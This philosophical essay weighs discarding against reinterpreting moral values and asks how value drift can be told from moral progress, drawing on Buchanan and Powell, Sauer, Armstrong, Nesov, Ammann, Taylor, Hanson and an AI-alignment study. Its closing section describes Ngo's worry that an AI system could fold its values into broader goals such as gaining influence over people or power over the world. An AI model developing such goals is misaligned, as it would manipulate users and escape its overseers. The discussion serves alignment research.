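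We can't learn from these cases which course usually works better. Philosophers picked them because they are dramatic and, mostly, because they approve of the results. Klenk and colleagues suspect selection bias in this literature, since nearly all the examples are changes the writers consider improvements. They mention one exception, Baker's discussion of Nazi medical ethics, which he regards as a real but terrible moral revolution. Failed reforms are also missing. Reformers who tried to put an old value to a new use and didn't persuade their neighbours may far outnumber those who succeeded, but they have been forgotten.

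We also can't see how each case would have gone under the other policy. The dispute between Garrison and Douglass is the closest we have to a comparison, because both men wanted to end slavery in the United States. But they influenced the same events, so their effects are hard to separate. Garrison may have helped Douglass by making him look moderate, and the war that ended slavery began when the slave states seceded, which neither man had planned.

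Which course worked better also depends on the standard of success. A banker and a Franciscan friar would judge the history of usury differently, and Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai have debated whether even the end of slavery was progress by standards that both sides shared. Whether a change counts as reinterpretation or abandonment also depends on how we describe the old value. Accepting usury was a reinterpretation if the value was fairness in exchange, and an abandonment if it was a refusal to profit from lending.

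A more convincing study would start from a list of campaigns chosen without regard to their results, such as every campaign to change the moral law of England between 1750 and 1850, including the failures. Some researchers would classify each campaign, without knowing its outcome, by whether its leaders wanted to restate an old value or drop it. Others would record whether the campaign succeeded, how long the change lasted and who was made worse off.

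## When should a value be discarded?

Some values seem to deserve no weight at all, regardless of how discarding values has usually turned out in past campaigns. For example, nobody now proposes to redefine the slaveholder's claim to own another person to preserve it in a better form. It is harder to say what such values have in common, and whether we would lose anything by giving them up.

### Values that put some people above others

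Pride of caste is hard to extend because it depends on a rank that most people lack. If everyone became a Brahmin, a man proud of being one would have nothing left to be proud of. Hospitality is easier to extend because villagers can care about one guest without thinking less of another.

Some reformers nevertheless tried to reinterpret caste. The Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, wanted to replace India's roughly four thousand castes with four classes, an ideal known as Chaturvarnya, and to assign people to them by worth rather than birth. B. R. Ambedkar, who came from an "untouchable" caste and later led the drafting of India's constitution, rejected the plan in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936). He wrote the text as a speech for a society of caste reformers in Lahore, but they objected to it and he never delivered it.

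Ambedkar found Chaturvarnya repellent, but he based his case against it on practical grounds. He argued that people who had inherited high status would not give it up to others who deserved it more, and that human abilities are too varied to sort into four kinds. He concluded that nobody could break caste without destroying the religious notions behind it. But he did not want to discard everything that came with caste, and he suggested that Hindus might find principles of liberty and equality in their own Upanishads.

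Dignity is a counterexample to the claim that values about rank can't be extended. It used to depend on a person's position, so a king had one dignity and a bishop another. Waldron (2009) thinks the modern idea of human dignity is still tied to rank, but gives everyone the same high rank. *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this "leveling up", though the reviewer was unpersuaded by most of Waldron's criticism of purely moral theories of dignity.

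Levelling up works for some privileges but not others. If only noblemen can count on a fair hearing in court, a society can give everyone else the same right, but it can't let everyone go first through the door. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer describes the end of aristocratic privilege, in Germany in 1919 and in Italy after the Second World War, as a case in which a small group rightly lost its elevated status. He and Waldron describe different parts of the same change, in which societies extended the protections that had come with rank and discarded the superiority. A nobleman who valued superiority for its own sake got nothing in exchange, and the argument for discarding old values is right about that part of his outlook.

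### Words one can refuse to use

Some moral concepts both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call them thick, a term they take from Bernard Williams. "Wrong" is a thin term because calling an act wrong only condemns it. Calling an act selfish also describes what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a bad act isn't selfish unless the agent put themselves ahead of others.

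People who reject the outlook behind a thick concept can end up accepting that outlook even when they deny that the concept applies. *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials* (Väyrynen 2009) uses the example of chastity. To call people chaste is, roughly, to say that their conduct shows a dedication to not being sexually provocative, and to praise them for it. Suppose the Pope calls an unmarried couple, Brad and Janet, chaste. A critic who answers that they aren't will seem to mean that they sleep together, or that they would like to. Either way, she would be accepting that chastity is good and disputing only whether Brad and Janet are chaste. But she actually thinks that being chaste would make their conduct no better.

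So the critic may refuse to use the word at all. Oscar Wilde was willing to call a short story disgusting and horrible, but when somebody suggested that it was blasphemous, he replied that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. The critic can't easily keep the word and leave out the praise, because listeners will hear the praise whatever she intends. Väyrynen compares this to ethnic slurs, which convey contempt even when the speaker feels none.

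Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that accepting a description can commit us to an evaluation. If someone causes offence by showing a lack of respect, they are rude, and if they are rude, they have done something bad. But the same reasoning would take us from "this dance is an overt sexual display" to "this dance is lewd" to "this dance is bad", and plenty of people accept the first statement and deny the last without contradicting themselves. Foot could say that these people are like someone who admits that a fruit is a dried plum but won't call it a prune. That reply might show that the dance is lewd, but it wouldn't show that anything is wrong with it.

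But anyone can refuse to use a word. A fundamentalist may object to "tolerant" as a term of praise, and an admirer of unrestrained capitalism may object to "selfish" as a term of abuse. Refusing the word shows that a person rejects the value, but they still have to argue that the features the word describes make no moral difference.

Defenders of chastity would say that critics understand it too narrowly. Church Life Journal's *Humanae Vitae and the Mystical Call of Chastity* treats it as a virtue of married couples too, and contrasts it with a modern view of sex in which the main safeguard is consent and not even temperance. The article has a point about consent, because someone can agree to sex that a selfish partner has pressed for. Temperance, the control of one's own appetites, helps explain what is wrong with the partner's behaviour. But it doesn't explain why people condemned engaged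 couples who slept together. It also applies to food and drink, and already has its own name. A critic can therefore value temperance and still refuse to praise anyone as chaste. She gives up the article's link between sex and procreation, but that link is part of what she disputes.

### What a value's origin can prove

People sometimes value a thing only because of a false belief, and when they learn the truth they can often rewind to what they cared about before the mistake. A debunking argument doesn't require such a belief. It explains why people hold a value in a way that makes their conviction worthless as evidence:

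1. People hold the value because of some process, such as natural selection or the influence of a ruling class.
2. That process would have convinced them whether or not the value deserved any weight.
3. Their conviction is therefore no evidence that it does.

*The Evolution of Moral Progress*, by Buchanan and Powell, describes several processes of this kind. Foot-binding, they report, began as a way for wealthy men to be more certain that their children were their own. Other families copied it, and false beliefs about its health benefits helped it spread. Once nearly every bride had bound feet, it no longer gave anyone an advantage, but the first family to stop would have had a daughter whom nobody would marry.

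A debunking argument takes away one kind of evidence for a value and leaves any other kind untouched. Suppose the village's founders took in travellers only because they hoped for free beds elsewhere. Their descendants could no longer say that the custom must be right because everyone feels that it is, but they would still have a reason to keep it, since the pedlar would freeze if they turned him away. Now suppose the villagers also bar families from the lower valley from the well because they feel that those families are unclean, and then discover that a headman invented the rule to get more water for his sheep. If nobody can offer a better reason for the rule, they should drop it, along with the disdain that kept it going. Buchanan and Powell similarly think that an evolutionary explanation of a destructive norm can be a particularly good reason to doubt it, provided that nobody can offer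 a reasoned justification for it.

A norm's origin also reveals little about what it does now. Buchanan and Powell suggest that caste rules may at first have protected the Vedic conquerors of India from unfamiliar parasites, and only later kept their descendants in power. This history is speculative, but the case against caste doesn't depend on it, because the harm caste does to people today is just as bad even if its rules began as a sensible protection against disease.

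Debunking arguments can also undermine more values than intended. Natural selection presumably shaped our love for our children as well as our distrust of strangers. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that it has influenced our values so thoroughly that believers in independent moral facts can't plausibly explain how we would know them. An argument this broad counts as much against the values a reformer wants to keep as against the ones she wants to drop. To single out one value, the reformer has to show that it has a worse origin than the others or lacks support that they have.

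### The need beneath a bad value

Even an ugly value may have grown out of a reasonable need. Some white Southerners in the United States have been ready to answer insults with violence, a tendency that Buchanan and Powell trace to settlers who herded livestock. A thief could drive off a herd in one night, and where there was no law to turn to, a reputation for revenge kept thieves away. Once we identify the herders' need as security, we can see that courts and police meet it better than revenge does.

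This doesn't show that we should reinterpret the herders' honour. A man who values revenge for its own sake will not feel that a police force has given him what he wanted. Meeting the need in another way replaces his value, unless we describe the value so broadly that the description becomes meaningless.

Identifying the need a value served is still useful, because it shows reformers what they have to supply. A village that condemned revenge before it had a constable would leave its herders defenceless, and they would probably go back to their guns. In other cases the need no longer exists. Buchanan and Powell mention the suggestion that bans on homosexuality helped small, vulnerable societies such as the biblical Israelites to keep up their birth rate. If so, a modern country wouldn't have to replace the bans with anything, since it doesn't need such a high birth rate to survive.

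### Taking matters out of morality

Buchanan and Powell count "proper de-moralization" as a form of moral progress. It happens when people rightly stop thinking some behaviour is wrong and come to see it as neutral or even commendable. Their examples include lending at interest, premarital sex, homosexuality, interracial marriage and refusing to die for king and country. They call the old prohibitions "surplus moral constraints". Removing one is progress, other things being equal, because it corrects a mistake about what morality requires and ends an unjustified limit on people's freedom.

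They emphasise that such limits can come from conscience as well as the law. A gay man who has learnt to think of his desires as sinful may stay alone for decades after Parliament has repealed every law against him. This is a strong reason for discarding the value itself, because he may go on punishing himself if his neighbours only tolerate him.

Sauer distinguishes de-moralizing an act, so that people no longer think of it in moral terms, from reversing the moral verdict on it. Buying life insurance once seemed scandalous because it put a price on a human life, but people now see it as just a way to manage risk. Many people have come to see rebelling against one's parents as good rather than bad, so they still think of it in moral terms.

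Both kinds of change can leave the underlying values unchanged. People who buy life insurance still think life is precious, and people still cared about fairness between lender and borrower after the ban on usury ended. The bans on interracial marriage are a clearer case for discarding a value, because the value behind them was racial purity, and no part of it is worth keeping. Buchanan and Powell's list is therefore better evidence that we should often discard rules than that we should often discard values.

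Conservatives object that a rule may do some good that nobody can see. Soldiers spend hours on parade-ground drill that is useless in battle, and the usual explanation is that it trains them to obey. Moral rules that look pointless might support the important ones in the same way. Buchanan and Powell offer a harder case, the stigma against unmarried women who have children. It seriously harms those women, but in a society that gives unmarried mothers no support, and where many poor women can't marry or would gain nothing by it, the stigma might conceivably benefit women as a group in the long run. Whether it does depends on disputed predictions, and on how to weigh the benefit to some women against the harm to others. But even if the prediction were right, the stigma would be useful only because of an injustice, which would be a reason to support the mothers first.

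Some conservatives go further and argue that old customs are probably beneficial because they have lasted, and that society is a seamless web, so changing one custom may disrupt all the others. Buchanan and Powell reply that harmful customs such as foot-binding also last, and that the two claims undermine each other. Customs can adapt to their surroundings gradually only if people can change one without disrupting the rest. If society were as delicate as these conservatives suggest, gradual adaptation could never have produced the wise customs they want to protect.

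Buchanan and Powell accept a more modest conservatism, which takes the risk of unexpected harm seriously, and they recommend trying changes on a small scale. Several places have allowed marijuana for medical use before going further, and some jurisdictions legalised gay marriage before others. The collapse that opponents of gay marriage predicted didn't happen. These cases are encouraging, but Buchanan and Powell also describe a de-moralization that was very far from proper, in which Nazi ideology persuaded ordinary Germans that they could do things to Jews that they had previously thought wrong to do to anyone.

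Discarding a value can also do less obvious harm. Sauer points out that moral disapproval of drugs, for example, helps some people stay away from them. When it disappears, people have to rely on their own judgement and self-control, and those who already find this hard lose the most. He warns that we often don't know which norms work, or why.

We may also lose information when we discard a value. Old verdicts record what people had learnt to notice over a long time, and the point of a rule may become clear only after it has gone. Buchanan and Powell stress how fallible people are about what morality requires, and that worry applies to their own test, which assumes a broadly liberal outlook. It requires a justification to appeal ultimately to the freedom and welfare of individuals, not to tradition or religious authority alone. By this test, many of the verdicts that Haidt and colleagues heard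 from maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre would be surplus. Even if that is correct, the test can't be what convinces the maids and gardeners.

A society that discards a value can limit the loss by keeping a record of the value. For example, it can end the stigma against unmarried mothers, write down why people once defended the stigma, and track how the mothers and their children fare. This does less harm than continuing to shame people, though a written record won't preserve the feelings that went with the value.

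### Old names

The Arya Samajists kept the names Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra for their four classes. Ambedkar thought this would have been enough to "make the reform futile" even if everything else about it had been sound, because every Hindu associated the names with a hierarchy based on birth and would go on thinking and acting accordingly. Väyrynen's point about thick concepts helps explain why. If listeners hear the old evaluation whatever the speaker intends, a reformer can't cancel it by announcing a new definition.

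But some words do lose their old meanings. Waldron proposes that we understand human dignity as a high-ranking status that everyone has, and few people now associate the phrase with the rank of a bishop. "Gentleman" likewise lost its connection with duelling. The names of the four classes may have been harder to change because people still used them to sort one another. In 1936, a man whose neighbours called him a Brahmin had usually inherited the name, along with a position that affected whom he could marry and eat with. If reformers had also called a man a Brahmin for his learning, nobody could have told which kind of Brahmin they meant. "Dignity" lost its old sense more easily because it came to apply to everyone and so no longer set anyone apart.

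An old word is therefore most dangerous while the old practice survives. But people may listen more readily to a reformer who uses words they love. The danger is a reason to discard the word, but not necessarily the value. Villagers who had come to associate "hospitality" with the innkeeper's prices could call their value "shelter" and care about it as before.

### Choosing between the two courses

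These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a doubtful value. A good test case is retribution, the value of making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, even when their suffering does no further good.

| Question | Answer that favours discarding | Retribution |
|---|---|---|
| What is left after removing false beliefs and convictions that have been debunked? | Nothing that would justify any of the old verdicts | Something: the innocent should not suffer for other people's crimes |
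| Can everyone share in what it protects? | No, it needs some people to be lower | Everyone can be safe from undeserved punishment |
| Could we justify it to those who pay for it? | No | Hardly, if a prisoner's last ten years in a cell help nobody |
| Does the old word still convey the old outlook? | Yes, so at least change the word | Yes: "he deserves it" still calls for suffering |
| Can we try doing without it, and go back? | Yes | Partly: courts can try shorter sentences |

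Answers to this question conflict. Sauer argues strongly for discarding the idea that anyone deserves punishment, because luck shapes people's lives, including their crimes, so deeply that the idea becomes hard to defend. He also reports that people say they care whether punishment works but pay little attention to evidence about deterrence. This suggests that their wish to see offenders suffer doesn't come from a concern for safety, and that they would probably have it whether or not it was justified.

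But retribution also limits punishment. It rules out hanging an innocent man to prevent a riot, or imprisoning a shoplifter for life as a warning to others. If we discard retribution and consider only what deters crime, we lose a reason against both.

When the answers to these questions differ, it helps to check whether the value has parts that people could hold separately. Retribution combines a demand that the guilty suffer with a limit, that nobody should suffer more than they deserve. The arguments about luck and about what we could say to the prisoner are mainly objections to the demand, so that is the part to discard.

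The limit can't survive unchanged either. If luck means that nobody deserves any punishment, then a rule against punishing people more than they deserve would forbid all punishment. The limit needs to be redefined, perhaps in terms of how fair a chance a person had to avoid being punished. The innocent man had no chance. The shoplifter had some, but a life sentence is far too harsh for failing once to take it. The new definition also rules out an ancient practice that Sauer mentions, in which the punishment for raping a man's daughter was to rape the rapist's daughter, who had no say in what her father did.

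Someone whose attacker goes free may still feel that something is missing. A public verdict that the attacker wronged her might be enough without a long sentence, or it might not. Sauer quotes Ralph Waldo Emerson's warning that if the law is too mild, "private vengeance comes in". A country could test that warning by shortening sentences for a few offences in one region and counting the revenge attacks. If the attacks rose, the demand that offenders suffer would still be unjustified, but courts would have to find another way to satisfy victims before they stopped acting on that demand.

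## How can value drift be told from moral progress?

People who ask whether morality has improved usually judge by their own values, which makes the past look like a path towards the present even if nothing guided it. Suppose the weight that a village gives to pride over humility moves one point up or down each generation, depending on a coin toss. Today's villagers think they have the balance about right. On average, the village would have been 1.5 points from that balance four generations ago and about 3.1 points from it sixteen generations ago. A local historian would conclude that the village's values had gradually improved, and would have concluded the same if the coin tosses had led to a different balance.

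A change in values can be both drift and progress, because drift depends on whether the earlier holder would endorse the change, and progress depends on whether the change is for the better. For example, if no argument could have persuaded a slaveholder to accept racial equality, his grandson's belief in equality is drift from the slaveholder's values, but it may still be progress.

### Armstrong and Wei Dai

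In 2019 Stuart Armstrong argued on LessWrong that some values have improved while others have only changed. He asked whether it would be better for someone to be free if they would be better off free than enslaved and freeing them cost society nothing. He thought almost everyone in history would say yes. Defenders of slavery therefore had to claim that slaves were better off enslaved, which was almost always false, or that other people gained enough to justify it. Armstrong concluded that the clear cases of progress are those in which people who were once treated badly are now treated better, and in which anyone who knew the facts would agree that they benefit. He expected this trend to continue as people learn more and grow richer.

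Other values have no such direction. Our ancestors would be horrified that we don't see our second cousins every fortnight and that we gossip about celebrities instead of our neighbours. They might admit that courts are fairer than private revenge and still ask why we have become so meek about our honour. People also have to balance pride with humility, or honesty with tact, and different cultures do this differently. Armstrong saw no reason to think these balances are getting better, so he expected our descendants to move away from ours.

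One reader objected that if such values wander at random, the result is different, not worse. Armstrong replied that by "degeneration" he meant other people's values moving away from our own. That use of the word is consistent, but our descendants could then say the same about us. Another reader thought the test question assumed away the dispute, because freeing a slave always deprives somebody of the use of that slave. The same reader recalled an 1848 Christian hymn that taught that God had placed the rich man in his castle and the poor man at the gate.

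Wei Dai raised a more general objection. If there are no moral facts, why should losing one value count as degeneration and losing another as progress? People who cared about their extended families for their own sake had a value that we have partly lost, but slaveholders who put their own welfare above that of their slaves had a value too, as did people who put their own race first.

Armstrong answered that someone who values family ties can want other families to have them too, and he saw nothing like this in slavery. He conceded that racism could be a value for its own sake, and suggested that slave owners might have developed it to justify slavery, which they had first wanted only as a means. Wei Dai responded by quoting white Southerners on the eve of the Civil War who wanted to preserve a way of life as well as slaves' labour. One of them, Harris, declared that Mississippi would rather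 see every member of the white race burn on a single pyre than accept equality with Black people. Another told poor white men who owned no slaves that their colour was a "title of nobility".

Armstrong's distinction survives this in a weaker form. Unlike a title of nobility, family feeling is a value everyone can share. But this is a reason to think one value better than the other, and Harris would have rejected it. He could hardly deny that freedom benefits the freed, but he and an abolitionist could agree on that and still disagree completely about how much it matters.

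It therefore helps to ask in what respect a change was an improvement. Andersson, in *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress*, discusses the worry that some values have no common measure. For example, modern societies are often said to have gained individual freedom and lost community, and perhaps no amount of one makes up for the other. Andersson replies that a comparison is incomplete until we say in what respect we are comparing things. Nobody can say whether Mozart was better than Michelangelo without adding "at music" or "at chess". Likewise, we can say that a society has progressed in personal freedom even if we can't say whether it has progressed in freedom as a whole, let alone in everything. Armstrong's two trends are then compatible, since people can come to treat the weak better and their cousins worse in the same century. Judging whether the gains outweigh the losses requires a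 further standard.

Wei Dai worried that developers might build an AI on the assumption that there are no moral facts, and that it might then extrapolate a value like racism from what people care about. This would be a mistake if moral facts do exist. Armstrong thought that such a system could include a person's wish to follow the moral facts if convincing evidence for them turned up. But he would give this wish only the weight it has now among the person's other wishes, which is large but limited, so it might not prevail.

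### The earlier holder's view of improvement

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong participant, defines drift from the standpoint of the people who held the old values. Their morality already includes some idea of which changes to it would be improvements, and changes of that kind count as moral development. Drift happens when people lose that idea, because it then no longer guides later changes.

Nesov compares this idea of improvement to a complicated computer program, and a person's current values to what the person has worked out so far about the program's output. Moral argument helps the person work out more of the output, while drift replaces the program. On this view, people can change their minds a good deal without drifting. But another participant noticed that if somebody secretly altered the program and left all our current values in place, we would feel no different. Nor would we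 notice anything odd about our later moral discoveries, because we would judge them by the altered program.

The standard also needs a limit on how people may reach their new values. The same participant thought that a good argument does not change the program, but rearranging the atoms in someone's brain does. Many methods, such as propaganda, schooling and drugs, fall between those two, and Nesov's definition does not classify them.

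Another difficulty is that the earlier holder may have been a bad judge. Harris's idea of improvement presumably didn't include equality. He might have changed his mind if he had known more about the people he despised, but his statement reads more like a settled preference than a mistake of fact. If it was a settled preference, the end of white supremacy in his family counts as drift by Nesov's standard.

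### How the change came about

Ammann proposes judging the process that changed people's values and leaving aside whether the new values are good. Three of her characters come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks and gradually learns to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the videos a recommendation system selects and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks.

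Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, although they end up with the same taste. Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, while the cult took that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case lies in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system served a company's commercial interests and may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems, which are increasingly able to influence what people value, should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent people from changing them legitimately.

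A reader objected that an acceptable change may leave no room for turning back, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann thought the objection had merit but preferred to keep the standard, even if that meant missing some good changes. She would not press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless it somehow secured legitimacy for everyone it affected.

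This standard works well for exposing manipulation, and we can apply it without first agreeing on which values are right. It works less well for slow changes across generations. Nigel Pleasants lost the racist attitudes of his childhood without noticing. He did not direct that process as Daniel did, yet few people would want him to regain those attitudes. Children also acquire their first values before they can direct anything. And a person may think freely and patiently and still arrive at a cruel view.

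### Comparing the two stories

The philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) proposes a third standard in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, which is to compare two moral positions by looking at the passage from one to the other. He borrows the idea from MacIntyre's account of science. We can tell a convincing story of how people came to understand motion better by moving from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's, but not an equally convincing one in reverse. This comparison doesn't depend on "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. Taylor complains that people who discuss moral disputes soon ask for criteria, and because deep disputes seldom have any, many conclude that reason can't settle them.

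The people best placed to explain a moral change are those who have made it. A gentleman who once fought duels and now apologises for his insults can say what he used to be afraid of and what he failed to see. If nobody who had gone from apologising to duelling could explain their change equally well, that would count in favour of apologising.

Taylor also doubts that people disagree about morality as much as they seem to. He points out that even the Nazis did not openly deny that murder is wrong. They claimed that their victims were less than human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger. Reasoning from premises that both sides accept can expose such special pleas. Many defences of slavery were special pleas, including the claim that slaves were better off enslaved. If all of them were, Nesov's standard would no longer protect the slaveholder, because on reflection he would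 have had to condemn his own practice. It is harder to find the special plea in Harris's remark about the pyre.

The weakness of Taylor's standard is that people sincerely describe opposite changes as growth. Some say they woke up when they lost their faith, and others say the same about finding it. Elsa, while she is in the cult, will say that she never understood music before. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises a related puzzle about people deciding whether to have a child. They may expect parenthood to change their values, and it is unclear whether they should consult their present values or their later ones. If parents are glad they had children and their childless friends are glad they didn't, each group's testimony supports the change it made. One critic of Taylor goes further, arguing that a relativist can accept all of his evidence and that someone who hears a story of growth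 and still refuses to change need not be irrational.

The standards give different answers even in fairly simple cases. Harris's grandson and the cousins in the table are invented.

| Change | The earlier holder's view | The process | The two stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's grandson accepts racial equality | Drift, unless Harris would have changed his mind on reflection | Mixed: war and new laws, then schooling and argument | Progress, if the grandson can explain what Harris failed to see and nobody can explain the reverse as well |
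| A family stops visiting its second cousins | Probably drift | Unclear, since nobody forced the change and nobody chose it | No answer: each generation can describe what the other lacked |
| Elsa comes to love jazz | Possibly neither, if she had nothing against jazz before | Illegitimate | Doubtful while only the cult's members tell the story |

We can be fairly confident when all three agree, and the reason for a disagreement is often informative. In the grandson's case, they disagree because Harris was protecting his own rank, which gives us a reason to set aside his view of what counts as an improvement. We have no similar reason to set aside the views of the cousins' grandparents.

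### A vote on gains in wisdom

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) based an experiment on a version of Taylor's standard. They wanted a record of people's values that could guide AI language models. They thought averaging people's opinions would throw away what some of them had learnt, so they asked people which values were wiser than others. They call one value wiser than another in a given situation if people who learn to choose by the first no longer need the second, for example because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it against other concerns.

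They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests that somebody might send to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and in the last, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The study then went through these steps:

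1. The language model GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a good reply should take into account, and asked about choices the participant had made in real life.
2. The model summarised the answers on a card, as a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could edit it.
3. GPT-4 grouped cards that might be better or worse versions of one another, and wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to the other.
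4. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. They could answer yes, no or not sure.
5. If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values by an arrow from the less wise to the wiser.

The researchers call the result a moral graph. It had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which the votes led from one value to others and back to the first. When participants were shown their value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. About 70% said they had learnt something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

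Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether the votes favoured people with relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants said they had had or considered one. The value they expressed most often, in 22% of these conversations, was "Informed Autonomy". As votes accumulated, it rose in a ranking that took into account chains of votes through other values, but slipped slightly in a simple count of the votes for each value. This is weaker evidence of expertise than it sounds, because the definition of experience leaves out women who would never consider an abortion, though they have also thought about the question.

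The most interesting finding is that people accepted a lower position for their own value, which suggests that they can recognise a gain in wisdom they have not made themselves. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain, and the researchers acknowledge that a persuasive story may have swayed the voters. A stricter test of Taylor's idea would show half the participants the same change in reverse. If they approved of that too, the votes would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes, not whether the change was a gain. The single cycle is not much reassurance either. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows can connect at most 100 of them, so the votes had few opportunities to contradict each other.

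The study's stories were also meant to show people clarifying or balancing a value, and to avoid cases in which they decide that something fundamentally different matters. It therefore provides more evidence about reinterpreting values than about discarding them. The interviewer steered participants away from slogans such as "Abortion is murder" and towards what they would attend to when advising the girl. People with opposite views could agree on that and still disagree about abortion. Participants didn't seem to resent the steering, since those who began with slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. The researchers were evaluating their own method, and all the participants were American. Some conflicts are struggles for power in which no wiser value will satisfy both sides, and for these the researchers suggest voting or separate AI models.

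### The case for letting values drift

Some people see no reason to resist drift. One contributor to LessWrong argued that people hold their values only because circumstances led them to, so if the circumstances change, the values may as well change too. The contributor saw the wish to keep present values as mostly attachment and a fear of impermanence. A similar argument from another discussion is that a future shaped by new values is worse from the old point of view and better from the new one, and nobody has a third point of view from which to choose between them.

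A critic replied that every value has causes, so the argument can't distinguish the values worth keeping from the rest. If it worked, it would show that no value is worth keeping. The critic compared himself to the winner of a race, who doesn't agonise over the possible worlds in which somebody else won. The critic accepts that he could have turned out not to care about people suffering, but he does care and will go on trying to prevent it. Carlsmith gave Lewis much the same answer.

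Taylor's distinction between two kinds of goal helps to decide which changes should worry us. If he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, he has lost nothing and has no reason to regret it. Other goals seem to demand our commitment, and someone who stopped caring about them would strike us as callous or morally perverse. We can let the first kind drift. The fact that we would no longer mind afterwards doesn't justify letting the second kind drift, because no longer minding is what seems callous or perverse.

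A better argument for tolerating drift is that our present values may be wrong. If the villagers of 1400 had found a way to fix their values permanently, their descendants would have inherited their views on heretics and serfs. That is a good reason to leave room for change, but it depends on the hope that some changes will be improvements, so someone who thinks that no values are better than others can't use it.

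### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks drift is dangerous because it threatens a culture's survival, a standard that doesn't depend on whose values are right. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave in 2024. Evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within a species, and Hanson believes the same holds for cultures. In the past there were many cultures, and famine and war eliminated those whose values served them badly. Over the last two centuries many cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war have become rarer. Values still change quickly within each culture, but there is much less selection to remove harmful changes.

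In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson argues that this drift is towards the attitudes of foragers, who were egalitarian and settled matters by talking until they agreed. He holds that farming societies later taught people to accept hierarchy, tradition and membership of small groups in a hostile world, but that as people became rich and safe, they could return to forager attitudes, which come to them more naturally. To test this, he asked three language models to list and classify 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods. Of the changes that the models could classify, 89% of those since 1926 were towards forager ways. The figures were 59% and 65% for the two centuries before that, and 37% for 1400 to 1726.

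Hanson likes many of the results, including a world in which clever young people argue about large questions. But he thinks forager habits lead elites to regulate too much and to change core values without asking whether a society can live by them. He expects our civilisation to fall and more traditional groups, such as the descendants of today's Amish and Haredim, to replace it. He thinks governments could reduce this danger by using betting markets to forecast the effects of policies, and societies could reduce it by committing to a sacred goal they can reach only if their civilisation survives.

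The test only weakly supports the theory. The models both selected and classified the changes, and nobody seems to have checked whether historians would make the same list. Forager and farmer styles are also broad enough to leave much room for judgement. One reader asked how anyone knows that people were egalitarian more than twelve thousand years ago. Another doubted the prediction about the Amish, which extends present birth rates far into the future.

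The theory also makes drift harder to identify. If modern values are forager values, then farmers were the ones who drifted, and the last few centuries have been a slow return. Whether a change counts as drift then depends on which ancestors we compare ourselves with. Hanson can avoid this problem by judging values only by whether the societies that hold them survive, but survival is a poor measure of moral progress. Slave societies and many other cruel arrangements lasted for thousands of years. His argument works better as a warning that a society may be unable to sustain a change even if it is an improvement by every moral standard we have.

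### Drift by small reinterpretations

People can drift by carefully reinterpreting a value many times, as well as by discarding values or falling under outside influence. Suppose the village starts with 100 verdicts about guests. In each generation, somebody proposes a better definition of hospitality, which keeps 95% of the remaining original verdicts, and no lost verdict returns. After n generations, the village has kept 100 × 0.95ⁿ of its original verdicts.

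| Redefinitions | Original verdicts kept, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 5 | 77 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 14 | 49 |
| 20 | 36 |

No generation makes a reckless change. Each compares the new definition with the one it inherited and finds that they give the same verdict in about nineteen cases out of twenty. Yet the final village keeps fewer of the founders' verdicts than the 40% kept by the invented fresh start in the earlier worked example, which took a single step. To keep 90% of the verdicts after twenty redefinitions, the villagers would have to keep about 99.5% each time.

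Real losses need not follow this pattern. Later generations might restore some verdicts, or argue repeatedly over the same few cases and leave the rest alone. Losing 64 verdicts also isn't in itself drift, since the founders might have been glad to give up many of them. But people who approve of one change may not approve of the changes that follow it. The founders may approve of the first redefinition, their children of the second and their grandchildren of the third, even though the third would have appalled the founders. A participant in the discussion with Nesov said he had thought each change in his own life an improvement when he made it, but together the changes had taken him a long way from where he started. The medieval friar who could not have recognised the later doctrine of usury is a historical example.

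People can't detect this kind of drift if they compare a proposed definition only with the previous version, as the villagers do. They also need to compare it with the founders' verdicts and, because people can reach the same verdicts for different reasons, with some record of why the founders cared.

Ngo fears that something similar could happen to an AI system. In *Value systematization* he supposes that training first gives a system a mixture of values, most of which people find acceptable. It may value honesty and obedience, and also things that people approve of only in some settings, such as forming emotional bonds with users. The system might then come to treat several of these values as special cases of a simpler one:

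| Earlier values | Possible broader value |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordination with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the person would have wanted under ideal conditions |

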